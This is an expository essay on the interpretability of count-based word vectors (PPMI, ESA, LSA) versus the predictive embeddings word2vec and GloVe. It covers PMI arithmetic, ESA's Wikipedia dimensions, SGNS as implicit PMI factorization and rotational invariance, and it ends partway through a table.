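# The interpretability cost of predictive word embeddings compared with count-based word vectors

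## What does it mean to read a word vector?

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, made so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. Each position in the list is a dimension. Researchers make these lists in two main ways. Count-based vectors come from counting how often each word in a large body of text, or corpus, occurs near every other word or in each document. Predictive embeddings, of which word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) are the best known, come from training, in which a program starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until they fit the way words occur together.

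In the simplest count-based vector, every number has a label, so a person can look up what it refers to. A predictive embedding packs similar information into a few hundred numbers that have no labels. The interpretability cost of predictive embeddings is the understanding a person loses by switching from the first kind of vector to the second. Estimating that cost requires deciding what counts as "reading" a vector and separating two changes that happened at about the same time: the move from counting to predicting, and the move from labelled to unlabelled dimensions.

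### Contexts, rows and angles

Both kinds of vector rest on the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed it in the 1950s. Turney and Pantel (2010) quote Firth's version in their survey, *From Frequency to Meaning*: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate the hypothesis in their textbook chapter, *Embeddings*, with the word *ongchoi*, which means water spinach. Suppose a reader who doesn't know the word sees it described as sauteed with garlic, served over rice and having leaves. If the reader has seen spinach and chard in the same contexts, they will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

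A context is whatever we count a word with. Lenci (2018), in *Distributional Models of Word Meaning*, uses Firth's sentence to show several ways to define it. For the target *know*, the context might be the nearby word *word*, *word* standing to the right, *word* as the direct object of the verb, or the text in which the sentence appears. The choice affects which words come out as similar. Counting by document tends to pair *car* with *race*, since both appear in texts on the same topic, while counting by neighbouring word tends to pair *car* with *van*. The width of the window also matters. Jurafsky and Martin report that with two words on each side, the closest words to *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, while with five on each side they were *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*.

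The counts go into a word-by-context matrix, with one row for each word and one column for each context. Each row is a word's vector. It records how often each context occurred but not the order, so this is called a bag-of-words method. In mathematics, a bag is a set that allows repeats. The bag {a, a, b, c, c, c} becomes the vector (2, 1, 3), whatever order its items are in. Predictive embeddings have no advantage here. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) point out in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* that word2vec and GloVe are also bag-of-words models.

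To compare two words, one takes the cosine of the angle between their rows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine divides the dot product by both lengths, which stops frequent words, which have large counts everywhere, from looking similar to everything. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors with no context in common. It can fall to −1 only if some entries are negative.

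A real matrix has many columns, often between 10,000 and 50,000 when the contexts are words. Most words never occur near most others, so the rows are sparse, meaning mostly zeros. Dense vectors have almost no zeros and are far shorter, typically between 50 and 1,000 dimensions.

### From counts to PMI

Raw counts make poor reading because common words swamp them. Take a corpus with three words of interest and three contexts:

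| Count | crown | juice | the | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| queen | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| apple | 0 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The cosine between *king* and *apple* is 0.5, and all of it comes from *the*, which has nothing to do with either. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) deals with this by comparing each count with what chance would produce:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

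P(w, c) is the share of all co-occurrences that belong to this word and this context, and P(w) × P(c) is the share expected if the two were unrelated. For *king* and *crown*, P(w, c) is 8/64, or 1/8. *King* and *crown* each account for 16 of the 64 co-occurrences, so the expected share is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The ratio is 2, and the PMI is log₂ 2 = 1. For *king* and *the*, the observed share is also 1/8, but *the* accounts for half of all co-occurrences, so the expected share is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. *Apple* and *juice* have an observed share of 1/4 and an expected share of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, so their PMI is 1.

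*King* never occurs with *juice*, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Positive PMI (PPMI) replaces every negative value with zero, which removes the infinities. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Vector Semantics and Embeddings*, an earlier draft of their chapter, give another reason for doing so. If two words each have a probability of one in a million, chance predicts that they will meet once in a trillion, and only an enormous corpus could show that they meet less often than that. The result for the small corpus is:

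| PPMI | crown | juice | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| queen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| apple | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each number now has a clear meaning. The 1 under *crown* means that *king* occurs with *crown* twice as often as chance predicts; a 2 would mean four times as often, and a 3 eight times. *King* and *queen* have a cosine of 1, *king* and *apple* have a cosine of 0, and a reader can find the column responsible for each value. Zeros are less clear, because PPMI gives a zero both to words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, such as *king* and *the*, and to words that never occur together, such as *king* and *juice*.

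Real counts show the same pattern. In Jurafsky and Martin's small table of Wikipedia counts, *information* occurs 3,982 times near *data*, while *cherry* occurs only 442 times near *pie*. Yet *information* and *data* have a PPMI of 0.09, which means they occur together barely more often than chance predicts. *Cherry* and *pie* have a PPMI of 4.38, or about 21 times as often as chance predicts.

PPMI is known to be biased toward rare events, as one of Lenci's examples shows. *Dog* occurs nine times with *eat* and once with *tell*, but *tell* occurs with nothing else in the table, so its PPMI with *dog* is 2.16, compared with 2.01 for *eat*. Someone reading that row from the highest value down would first see an association between dogs and telling, which is clearly labelled but gives almost no useful information.

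### Counting, predicting and compressing

We call a count-based vector explicit if it is uncompressed and each dimension corresponds to one named context. The rows of a PPMI matrix are explicit vectors, as are the vectors of explicit semantic analysis (ESA), which represents a word by its weights in Wikipedia articles. Each ESA dimension is therefore labeled with an article's title.

Explicit vectors treat each context as a separate feature, so one word's occurrence near *car* and another's near *automobile* do not make their vectors more similar. The usual remedy is compression. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to reduce a matrix to fewer dimensions, replaces the thousands of context columns with a few hundred new ones that preserve as much of the original variation as possible. Each new column mixes many old ones, so it no longer has a label that names a single context.

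Word2vec learns dense vectors without building the matrix. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released it in 2013 as a software package with two training methods. The more relevant one here is skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), which learns to tell words that occur near a given word from words drawn at random, and keeps the learned numbers as the vectors. Jeffrey Pennington and colleagues released GloVe (Global Vectors) in 2014. It also learns a dense vector for each word, but from a table of co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus. Both SGNS and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in.

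GloVe is usually classed as a predictive embedding, although it learns from counts. Lenci lists it among the count models, while Levy and colleagues follow the more common practice of grouping it with SGNS and attribute the naming to "historical reasons". There is a case for the common practice, because GloVe's vectors, like word2vec's, are parameters that a training procedure adjusts to fit a target, and nobody can trace a dimension back to a column of counts. In *GloVe*, Pennington and colleagues (2014) aimed to combine the efficient use of global counts with the regular geometry that had made word2vec famous. They also argued that counting and predicting are not fundamentally very different, since both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics.

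That leaves two contrasts, and the five methods fall into them like this:

| | Explicit: each dimension is a named context | Compressed: a few hundred unnamed dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based | PPMI, ESA | SVD |
| Predictive | none of the five | SGNS, GloVe |

SVD involves no prediction, yet its dimensions still have no labels. In the lecture slides *Count-based (explicit) vector semantic models*, Kutuzov (2023) reduces count vectors to just two dimensions. Nobody can interpret the two numbers directly, even though, as Kutuzov notes, there is still nothing "neural" about the model. SGNS differs from PPMI in both compression and training method, so comparing the two can't show which difference makes SGNS harder to read. Comparing PPMI with SVD shows the effect of compression while the counts stay the same, and comparing SVD with SGNS comes closer to showing what the training method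 adds.

### Labels, coherent dimensions and readable words

"Interpretable" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a vector can satisfy one of them while failing the others.

In the simplest sense, a word vector is readable if each of its dimensions has a label. Explicit vectors meet this condition by construction, because each dimension corresponds to exactly one context. Lenci writes that it is usually difficult, if not impossible, to give a dimension of a compressed vector a clear meaning.

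Dimension-level interpretability is the degree to which the words scoring highest on one dimension share a meaning that a person can name. In the small corpus, the top words in the *crown* column are *king* and *queen*, which share the meaning "royalty". A reader could work out roughly what this column represents even without its heading. A heading also doesn't guarantee interpretability, since the top words in a column headed *bank* may mix river words with money words. Researchers usually measure this kind of interpretability with a word intrusion test, in which a judge has to spot the one word that does not belong among a dimension's top words.

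*Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023) gives an example of word vectors that are hard to interpret. The researchers trained word2vec on the British National Corpus, kept the 100 strongest dimensions of each word, and listed the top words on the three strongest dimensions for *insulin*, *mint* and *oxygen*. One dimension appeared in all three lists, and its top words were *scalar*, *tablespoon*, *vesicular* and *dystrophy*.

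The same researchers introduced vector-level interpretability, the degree to which a person can make sense of all the active dimensions of one word. It depends as much on the number of active dimensions as on their quality. Guillot and colleagues set the target at roughly ten, based on psychological experiments about how many features people list when they describe a concept and how many items they can hold in memory. An explicit vector can do badly by that standard. Every entry in the PPMI row of a common word has a label, but there may be thousands of entries, too many for anyone to take in as a description of the word.

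When people call count-based vectors "interpretable", they usually mean only that the vectors' dimensions have labels. Having labels is an advantage, but it is the weakest of these claims to interpretability.

### What stays readable without labels

Even when the dimensions of a dense embedding have no names, a reader can still interpret a word's vector by looking at which words lie closest to it. Jurafsky and Martin list GloVe's nearest neighbours for *frog*: *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria*, *leptodactylidae*, *rana*, *lizard* and *eleutherodactylus*, most of them frogs or families of frogs. Kutuzov gets a similar list for *hippocampus* from count vectors, starting with *cortex* and *amygdala*, and observes that such lists describe much of the word's meaning. Cosine similarity is calculated over all the dimensions together, so finding these neighbours doesn't require knowing what any single dimension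 stands for.

A word's nearest neighbours are less informative than labelled dimensions. In Lenci's table of neighbours from a word2vec model, the nearest neighbour of *smart* is *dumb*, ahead of *clever*. The list doesn't show what the two words share or how they differ. With explicit vectors, a reader could at least look up the contexts that made them similar.

The two standard benchmarks for word vectors also work on whole vectors. Word similarity tests use human ratings of word pairs. WordSim-353 has 353 noun pairs rated from 0 to 10, with *plane* and *car* at 5.77. SimLex-999 measures similarity in a stricter sense, so *cup* and *mug* should score high but *cup* and *coffee* should not. A model's score is the correlation between the human ratings and the cosines between its vectors for each pair.

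In an analogy test, the model has to find the missing word in puzzles such as *man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what. The usual method subtracts the vector for *man* from the vector for *king*, adds the vector for *woman*, and takes the word whose vector is nearest to the result, which should be *queen*. The score is accuracy, the share of puzzles the model gets right. The nearest word is often one of the three words in the question, or a variant of one, so testers have to rule those out beforehand, which helps the score.

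Neither score depends on what any one dimension means, so a model can do well on both without having any readable dimensions. Guillot and colleagues mention raw co-occurrence matrices as an example of the reverse, since they are interpretable but do poorly on standard evaluations. Researchers also test vectors on downstream tasks, which are applications that take word vectors as input, such as sentiment classification. Vectors can do well on these tasks too, whether or not a person can read them.

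## What can a person read off a count-based vector?

A PPMI table with three columns is easy to read, but real ones are far wider. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, built one from about 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They mainly tested whether explicit vectors could solve analogy puzzles as well as word2vec, but they also looked at what the vectors contained. Their contexts were the words up to two places before or after the target. They counted each position separately, so *the* just before a word and *the* two places after it are different contexts. That gives about four columns for each of the 189,533 words in the vocabulary, or some 758,000 in total.

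### What *king* and *queen* share

*King* has non-zero values in 51,409 of those columns. The three highest are for *tut* and *jeongjo* one word after *king*, and *adulyadej* two words after it. These names belong to the monarchs Tutankhamun, Jeongjo of Korea, and Bhumibol Adulyadej of Thailand, whose first name comes between *king* and *adulyadej*. Someone who recognised the names could work out from these entries alone that *king* is a title for a ruler. The word2vec vectors that Levy and Goldberg trained on the same text have 600 numbers per word, none of which corresponds to a particular context word that a reader could look up.

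Explicit vectors also let a reader see what two words have in common. The dot product in the cosine formula is a sum with one term for each context, so multiplying the two rows entry by entry shows how much each context contributes to the similarity. A context contributes nothing if either row has a zero for it. In the small PPMI table, *king* and *queen* are both (1, 0, 0), so their product is (1, 0, 0), and *crown* accounts for all of their similarity. *Apple* is (0, 1, 0), so its product with *king* is (0, 0, 0), and their similarity is zero.

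Levy and Goldberg did this for seven pairs of words that share what they call an aspect, such as royalty or height. Here are some of the highest-scoring contexts for three of the pairs, where +1 means one place after the word and −2 means two places before it:

| Pair | Aspect | High-scoring contexts |
|---|---|---|
| queen, king | royalty | savang +1, uncrowned −1, sisowath +1, tupou +1, majesty −1 |
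| yen, ruble | currency | devalue −2, banknote +1, denominated +1, billion −1, pegged +2 |
| Berlin, Canberra | capital city | hotshots −1, embassy −2, 1925-26 +2, consulate-general +2, meetups −2 |

The contexts in the currency row nearly define the word as something that governments devalue or peg, that comes in banknotes and that people count in billions. The method can also pick up grammar. For *sweetest* and *tallest*, the top contexts include *world's*, *asia's* and *america's* just before the word, as in "the world's tallest".

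These examples are illustrations rather than a test, because Levy and Goldberg chose the pairs knowing which aspect they were looking for. The row for *woman* and *queen* suggests how much that knowledge helps. Levy and Goldberg label its aspect "female", but its top contexts are mostly names of queens and other royal women, such as *estrid*, *ketevan*, *adeliza* and *gunnhild*. A reader who saw the list without the label would probably call it "queens". Levy and Goldberg explain that the two words share a great many contexts, including royal ones, because a queen is a woman.

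### Too many labels, and rare ones first

Reading the whole row for *king* at one entry per second would take more than 14 hours, and the row for *and* has 474,234 non-zero entries. These are extreme cases. The median word in Levy and Goldberg's table has 415 non-zero entries, fewer than the 600 numbers in their word2vec vectors, but about 40 times the ten or so active dimensions that Guillot and colleagues set as a target for a readable vector. In practice a person reads only the top of the row, so what they see depends heavily on how the row is sorted.

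Sorting by PPMI puts rare words first, as it did with *tell* in Lenci's row for *dog*, because of how PMI is calculated. If a context word occurs only near the target word, then P(w, c) equals P(c), and the PMI becomes log₂ [1 / P(w)], the highest value the target can have with any context. A surname that occurs only after *king* reaches this maximum however rare it is. If half the occurrences of *throne* were near *king*, *throne* would score exactly one point lower, even if it were a thousand times as common as the surname. Levy and Goldberg had dropped every word that occurred fewer than 100 times, but obscure names still ranked highest.

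When Levy and Goldberg sorted the shared contexts of *woman* and *queen* by frequency instead of PPMI, they found *she*, *her* and a long list of ordinary women's names, which fit the label "female" much better. These contexts were already in the vectors, but PPMI ranked them low. Sorting by PPMI probably obscures grammatical differences too. Levy and Goldberg point out that *will* occurs before *walk* but never before *walking*. Differences like this depend on a few very common words, which PPMI tends to rank low.

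Some labels are also poor guides to meaning. It is easy to see why *embassy* would occur near the names of capital cities, but *hotshots* and *1925-26* are puzzling. The vector alone doesn't show why they appear, but each dimension is a named context, so a reader can search the corpus for the sentences that produced the number.

### Wikipedia articles as dimensions

If neighbouring words make awkward labels, one remedy is to choose contexts that mean more to a reader. Explicit Semantic Analysis (ESA) uses encyclopedia articles for this reason. Gabrilovich and Markovitch described its vectors as "easy to explain to human users" in *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2007), and set out the full procedure in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2009).

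Gabrilovich and Markovitch started with a November 2005 copy of Wikipedia, which had 910,989 articles. They removed articles that were very short or had few links, along with pages about specific dates and pages that only list the meanings of a term. The remaining 171,332 articles became the dimensions. They call these articles concepts, on the grounds that each covers a single topic.

Each word then gets a weight for each article, using a scheme called tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

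weight(w, a) = [1 + log count(w, a)] × log(n / n_w)

Here count(w, a) is the number of times word w occurs in article a, n is the number of articles, and n_w is the number of articles that contain w. If w does not occur in a, the weight is zero. For a word that occurs ten times in an article, the first factor is 3.3, using natural logarithms. If one article in a hundred contains the word, the second factor is 4.6 and the weight is about 15. If half of all articles contain it, the weight is only 2.3, and if every article does, the weight is zero. Like PMI, tf-idf gives less weight to words that occur everywhere. A further step rescales the weights so that long articles don't dominate.

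Common words still have long rows, so Gabrilovich and Markovitch prune them. They sort a word's articles from highest weight to lowest and slide a window of 100 articles down the list. Once the weights within the window differ by less than 5% of the word's top weight, they cut off the rest, assuming those articles are only loosely connected with the word. This cut *link* from 106,988 articles to 838, and *number* from 52,244 to 1,360. Only 4,866 of the 296,157 words needed pruning.

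The vector for a longer text is the average of its words' vectors, which helps with ambiguous words. *Mouse* has high weights for articles about the rodent and the computer device, while *screen* has high weights for articles about window screens and computer screens. In a sentence about buying a mouse and a screen, the computer articles get high weights from both words, so they rank highest in the average.

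For the headline "Bernanke takes charge", the articles with high weights include *Ben Bernanke*, *Federal Reserve*, *Alan Greenspan* (Bernanke's predecessor as chairman), *Monetarism* and *inflation and deflation*. *Concept-Based Information Retrieval using Explicit Semantic Analysis* (Egozi, Markovitch and Gabrilovich, 2011) lists ten articles for the single word *investor*, starting with *Investment*, *Angel investor* and *Stock trader* and ending with *Ponzi scheme*. These labels are much easier to use than *jeongjo +1*. A reader can also compare two lists, much as Levy and Goldberg did by multiplying rows. *RNA* and *DNA* share four of their top 20 articles: *Transcription (genetics)*, *Gene*, *RNA* and *Cell (biology)*.

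ESA also agreed with human judgements better than the methods that Gabrilovich and Markovitch compared it with, including latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compresses a table of words and documents with SVD. On the word pairs of WordSim-353, the correlation with human ratings was 0.75 for ESA and 0.56 for LSA. On 1,225 pairs made from 50 short news texts, it was 0.72 for ESA and 0.60 for LSA. The gap doesn't show that labelled dimensions are better than compressed ones, because the LSA scores came from two earlier studies, one that trained LSA on a different encyclopedia and one that trained it on a set of news documents. Some of ESA's lead may come from its use of Wikipedia.

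### A readable mistake

Good labels can still give a misleading account of a text. Egozi and colleagues used ESA to search a collection of about 528,000 documents, most of them newswire. The results for the query "Estonia economy" included a short report about an Estonian cyclist winning Olympic gold. The researchers traced this to the query's top ten articles, which included *Economy of Estonia* but also *Estonia at the 2000 Summer Olympics*, two more articles about Estonia at the Olympics, and *Estonia national football team*. The sports articles never mention the economy, but they repeat *Estonia* so often that their weight for this one word put them in the top ten.

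A person reading that vector would conclude that the query was partly about sport. Each label correctly names the article that produced the number, but the list misdescribes the query. With concepts alone, ESA also performed worse overall than ordinary keyword search, scoring 0.176 against 0.248 on mean average precision, a measure that rewards placing relevant documents near the top.

But the labels did let the researchers see which articles were causing trouble, so they added a step that drops unhelpful articles from the query's vector. A system that combined the remaining concepts with keywords did better than keywords alone. The strongest practical argument for labelled dimensions seems to be that a person can trace an error in a vector to its source.

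### Does ESA need its articles to be concepts?

Gabrilovich and Markovitch credited ESA's success to the human knowledge in Wikipedia, where each article explains one idea. Anderka and Stein (2009) called this explanation the concept hypothesis and argued that it was wrong. In *Collection-Relative Representations* (2009), they describe the hypothesis as claiming that each document used as a dimension describes exactly one concept and that the concepts are "orthogonal", meaning roughly that they don't overlap.

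To test it, they kept the ESA procedure and replaced the articles. One replacement collection consisted of Wikipedia articles merged at random in groups of ten, so that no document had a single topic. Another consisted of news stories from the Reuters agency, which nobody wrote to explain a concept. In a third, the "documents" were just random numbers. The researchers scored each version on the 50 news texts that Gabrilovich and Markovitch had used and on TREC-8, a search benchmark with 528,155 documents and 50 queries. With 10,000 documents as dimensions, the results were:

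| Documents used as dimensions | Correlation with human ratings, 50 news texts | Mean average precision, TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain word vectors) | 0.717 | 0.110 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.784 | 0.160 |
| Ten random articles merged into each document | 0.767 | 0.168 |
| Reuters news stories | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Random numbers | 0.716 | 0.132 |

Merging the articles made little difference, and Reuters did slightly better than Wikipedia on both tests. Stein and Anderka concluded that the concept hypothesis does not hold and that the size of the collection matters more than its topics. However, adding more articles stops helping fairly soon. On the news texts, Wikipedia scored 0.742 with 1,000 articles, 0.784 with 10,000 and 0.781 with 200,000. In *Econo-ESA in semantic text similarity*, Rahutomo and Aritsugi (2014) fitted a curve to these figures and proposed using half as many articles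 to save computing time.

The result with random numbers is weaker evidence against the concept hypothesis than it appears. Comparing a text with thousands of random vectors roughly preserves the angles between texts, so on the news texts this version only reproduces the score of the plain word vectors. It also could not use the part of tf-idf that gives common words less weight. Without that part, Wikipedia scored 0.724 and 0.141, slightly above random numbers on both tests. The merged articles and the Reuters stories are much stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

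The first row of the table also weakens the case for ESA. Gabrilovich and Markovitch had taken their figure for plain word vectors from an earlier study, which reported correlations between 0.1 and 0.5 on the 50 news texts. Stein and Anderka got 0.717 with plain word vectors on the same texts, almost exactly what Gabrilovich and Markovitch had reported for ESA. ESA still did better in the new experiments, but by much less than the original comparison suggested.

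Egozi and colleagues replied that Anderka and Stein had tried only one application, on a tiny and uniform set of 50 news documents. They suggested that this might explain why Reuters, another news source, had done best. The TREC-8 results come from a larger collection and a second application, but TREC-8 is also mostly newswire, so Reuters may have had an advantage on both tests. A news advantage can't explain why the merged articles did about as well as the Wikipedia version, though, because they contain the same encyclopedia text with the one-topic-per-document structure destroyed.

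A little algebra shows how this is possible. Let A be the table of weights, with a row for each word and a column for each document, and let x and y be the word vectors of two texts. ESA turns them into Aᵀx and Aᵀy, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Before the division by length, their similarity is:

(Aᵀx) · (Aᵀy) = xᵀ(AAᵀ)y

AAᵀ is a table with a row and a column for every word. To get the entry for two words, one multiplies their weights in each document and adds up the results over all documents. The entry is high if the words tend to occur in the same documents, but it doesn't depend on which documents those were or what they were about. *Investor* and *dividend*, for example, will often occur together whether the documents are encyclopedia articles, news stories, or articles merged ten at a time.

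Gottron, Anderka and Stein (2011), in *Insights into Explicit Semantic Analysis*, built a probabilistic model of the weights to explain how the size and make-up of the collection affect the similarity scores. *Thematically Reinforced Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2014) reports their view that relatedness depends on how often terms occur together, whether or not the documents correspond to concepts. It also reports their finding that, for specialised texts, a collection on the same subject helps, while a general one such as Wikipedia adds noise.

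A reader can tell from the titles where each number came from, but the titles aren't the reason the similarities are good. Gabrilovich and Markovitch note that titles are only a convenient way to refer to articles and that the procedure never uses them. A dimension made from ten unrelated articles would be nearly useless to a reader, yet it works about as well as one with a clear title. A designer can thus pick the collection with the clearest titles and lose little or no accuracy. Egozi and colleagues similarly argue in Wikipedia's favour that people can read its concepts, whatever the source of the performance.

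### When SVD removes the labels

LSA starts from much the same table as ESA, but the labels go once SVD has compressed it.

A very small example shows what happens to them. Suppose there are two contexts, *car* and *automobile*. *Driver* has the values (2, 1) and *motorist* has (1, 2), so their cosine is 0.8. SVD replaces the two columns with two new ones. The first is the sum of the old columns divided by √2, and the second is their difference divided by √2:

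| | (car + automobile) / √2 | (car − automobile) / √2 |
|---|---|---|
| driver | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| motorist | 2.12 | −0.71 |

The first new column captures most of the variation, so compression keeps it and drops the second. *Driver* and *motorist* now have the same vector, and their cosine rises to 1. Landauer and Dumais, who proposed LSA as an account of how people learn word meanings, argued that compressing to the right number of dimensions can greatly increase what a learner gets from limited experience. But the merged column has no label of its own, and a real LSA dimension combines thousands of documents, some with positive weights and some with negative.

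A reader might still call the first column "motoring", and many researchers read LSA's dimensions in this way. SVD splits the original table M into three:

M ≈ U Δ Vᵀ

U has a row for each word and a column for each new dimension, V has a row for each document, and Δ holds a number for the importance of each dimension. To interpret a dimension, a person lists the words with the largest weights in its column of U and looks for a theme. Cimiano, Schultz and colleagues (2009) write in *Explicit Versus Latent Concept Models for Cross-Language Information Retrieval* that LSA groups related terms into concepts, which they describe as latent topics. Evangelopoulos (2013) describes in *Latent semantic analysis* using the method to categorise documents and summarise large collections, which would make little sense if the dimensions had no connection with subject matter.

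Egozi and colleagues are more doubtful, writing that concepts extracted this way may not match anything a person would recognise. The small example suggests that each view can be right about some dimensions. "Motoring" is a fair name for the first column, but the second measures whether a word is more strongly associated with *car* than with *automobile*, which few people would call a topic. Real LSA vectors keep a few hundred columns, which SVD selects by how much variation they preserve, so none of them has to have a theme.

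It is also unclear whether giving up the labels improves performance. Cimiano and colleagues compared ESA with LSA on finding a document's translation among thousands of texts in another language, and ESA was clearly better. But ESA had 10,000 dimensions at its best setting, while LSA had at most 500 and was still improving when the researchers reached the limit of their servers' computing capacity.

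## Why do the dimensions of word2vec and GloVe have no readable meaning?

In LSA, a researcher builds a table with named columns and SVD mixes the columns together, so it is easy to see how the labels disappear. Word2vec never builds such a table. But Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), showed that SGNS implicitly fits a table of word-context values that is almost the same as the PMI matrix, which makes it possible to trace what happens to the labels in word2vec too.

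### What SGNS optimises

SGNS learns one vector for each word and another for each context. The contexts are nearby words, so *king* has one vector as a target and a second as a neighbour of other targets. The word vectors are the rows of a table W, and the context vectors are the rows of a table C. Both tables have d columns, one for each dimension.

The program goes through the corpus one word-context pair at a time. For each pair it draws k random contexts, the negative samples, and adjusts the vectors so that the real pair gets a high dot product and the random pairs get low ones. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave the quantity to maximise for a real pair (w, c) as:

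log σ(w · c) + k × E[log σ(−w · c′)]

Here c′ is a random context, E is the average over such contexts, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. They introduced this as a faster substitute for predicting the neighbouring word itself, which would require summing over the whole vocabulary at every step. They recommended a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones.

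### The table behind the training

To find the best value for one dot product, Levy and Goldberg collected all the terms that involve it. Let n be the number of times w and c occur together, and m the number that chance predicts, which is count(w) × count(c) / N, where N is the total number of pairs. If the program draws random contexts in proportion to their frequency, it will pair w with c about k × m times as a negative sample. With x standing for w · c, the terms add up to:

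ℓ(x) = n log σ(x) + k m log σ(−x)

This is highest where its slope is zero:

n σ(−x) − k m σ(x) = 0

Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals eˣ, the solution is eˣ = n / (k m). Taking logarithms gives:

w · c = log(n / m) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

PMI is the logarithm of the ratio n / m. In the small corpus, *king* and *crown* occur together 8 times, compared with 4 expected by chance. With one negative sample (k = 1), the best dot product is log 2, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms used here, which is the same as a PMI of 1 in base 2. With five, it is log(2/5), or −0.92. *King* and *juice* never occur together, so n is zero and the best dot product is minus infinity. Levy and colleagues point out that a moderately negative number does almost as well. With k = 1, the penalty for this pair is 2.77 at a dot product of 0 and only 0.03 at −5.

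The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its best value independently of the others, which requires enough dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary of 189,533 words and as many contexts gives about 36 billion dot products. With 500 dimensions, W and C together contain only about 190 million numbers. An exact fit requires d to be at least the rank of the PMI matrix, which is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a linear combination of the others. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) notes that real models never meet this condition.

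When the fit can't be exact, SGNS prioritizes frequent pairs because they contribute more terms to the objective. Levy and Goldberg estimated how far the objective's value for trained vectors was from the best possible value. With one negative sample, the gap was 31% for 100 dimensions, 29% for 500 and 7% for 1,000.

### GloVe fits nearly the same table

GloVe starts from ratios of probabilities. In the six-billion-word corpus used in *GloVe*, the probability of finding *solid* near *ice* is 8.9 times the probability of finding it near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio is 0.085, while for *water* and *fashion*, which don't distinguish the two, it is close to 1. Pennington and colleagues wanted differences between word vectors to reproduce these ratios, and this led them to fit dot products to the logarithms of counts. GloVe minimises:

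J = Σ f(X) × (w · c + b_w + b_c − log X)²

X is the number of times w and c occur together, with nearer neighbours counting for more. The sum covers every pair that occurs at least once. The biases b_w and b_c are single numbers learned for each word and each context, and they can account for how common the word and the context are. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise, so a pair with a count of 1 has about 3% of the weight of a pair with a count of 100.

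Levy and colleagues show how close this is to SGNS. If b_w were fixed at log count(w) and b_c at log count(c), the best dot product would be:

w · c = log X − log count(w) − log count(c) = PMI(w, c) − log N

SGNS subtracts log k from the PMI, and this version of GloVe subtracts log N. The match is only approximate in practice, because GloVe learns its biases and skips pairs that never occur, while SGNS can draw such pairs as negative samples. Still, both methods fit dot products to a table whose rows and columns have names, and only the d columns that W and C share are unnamed.

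### Each dimension has to serve many contexts

In the small corpus, a single dimension can represent two contexts, *crown* and *juice*. Suppose SGNS had only one dimension. It could give *king* and *queen* the value 1 and *apple* the value −1. As contexts, *crown* could have the value 1, *juice* −1 and *the* 0. The dot product would then be 1 for *king* and *crown*, 1 for *apple* and *juice*, and −1 for *king* and *juice*, which never occur together. All the dot products with *the* would be 0, matching its PMI of 0 with all three words.

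This is a good fit for so little storage, but the dimension no longer corresponds to one context. The best name for it would be "*crown* rather than *juice*". If a third context shared the dimension, the name would be even more complicated.

Real models compress much more. Mikolov and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors for 692,000 words, and even Levy and Goldberg's earlier experiment, which used 600 dimensions, had only one dimension for every 316 words in the vocabulary. The context vectors are dense too, so almost every context has some weight on every dimension, rather than belonging to one of 600 separate groups. Fully labeling one dimension would take a whole column of C, with 189,533 positive and negative weights.

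### The axes can turn without changing the fit

Compression is only part of the reason. Even where a few dimensions would be enough to keep the contexts separate, neither the word2vec nor the GloVe objective favors putting one context on each dimension.

SGNS and GloVe use the vectors only through dot products. Take any d × d matrix A that is invertible, meaning that some other matrix A⁻¹ undoes its effect. Replace W by WA and C by C(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The new table of dot products is:

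(WA)(C(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = WAA⁻¹Cᵀ = WCᵀ

The table is unchanged, so the loss, which measures how badly the vectors fit, is unchanged too. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) make this argument for word2vec, GloVe and LSA in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) states that, as a result, "any orientation of the embeddings is valid" for SGNS.

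Dropping the empty *the* column from the small PPMI table leaves *king* and *queen* at (1, 0) and *apple* at (0, 1). Giving *crown* the context vector (1, 0), *juice* (0, 1) and *the* (0, 0) reproduces every value in the table. Now turn everything by 45 degrees. A rotation is its own (A⁻¹)ᵀ, so the words and the contexts turn together:

| | Before: dimension 1 | Before: dimension 2 | After: dimension 1 | After: dimension 2 |
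|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen (words) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| apple (word) | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
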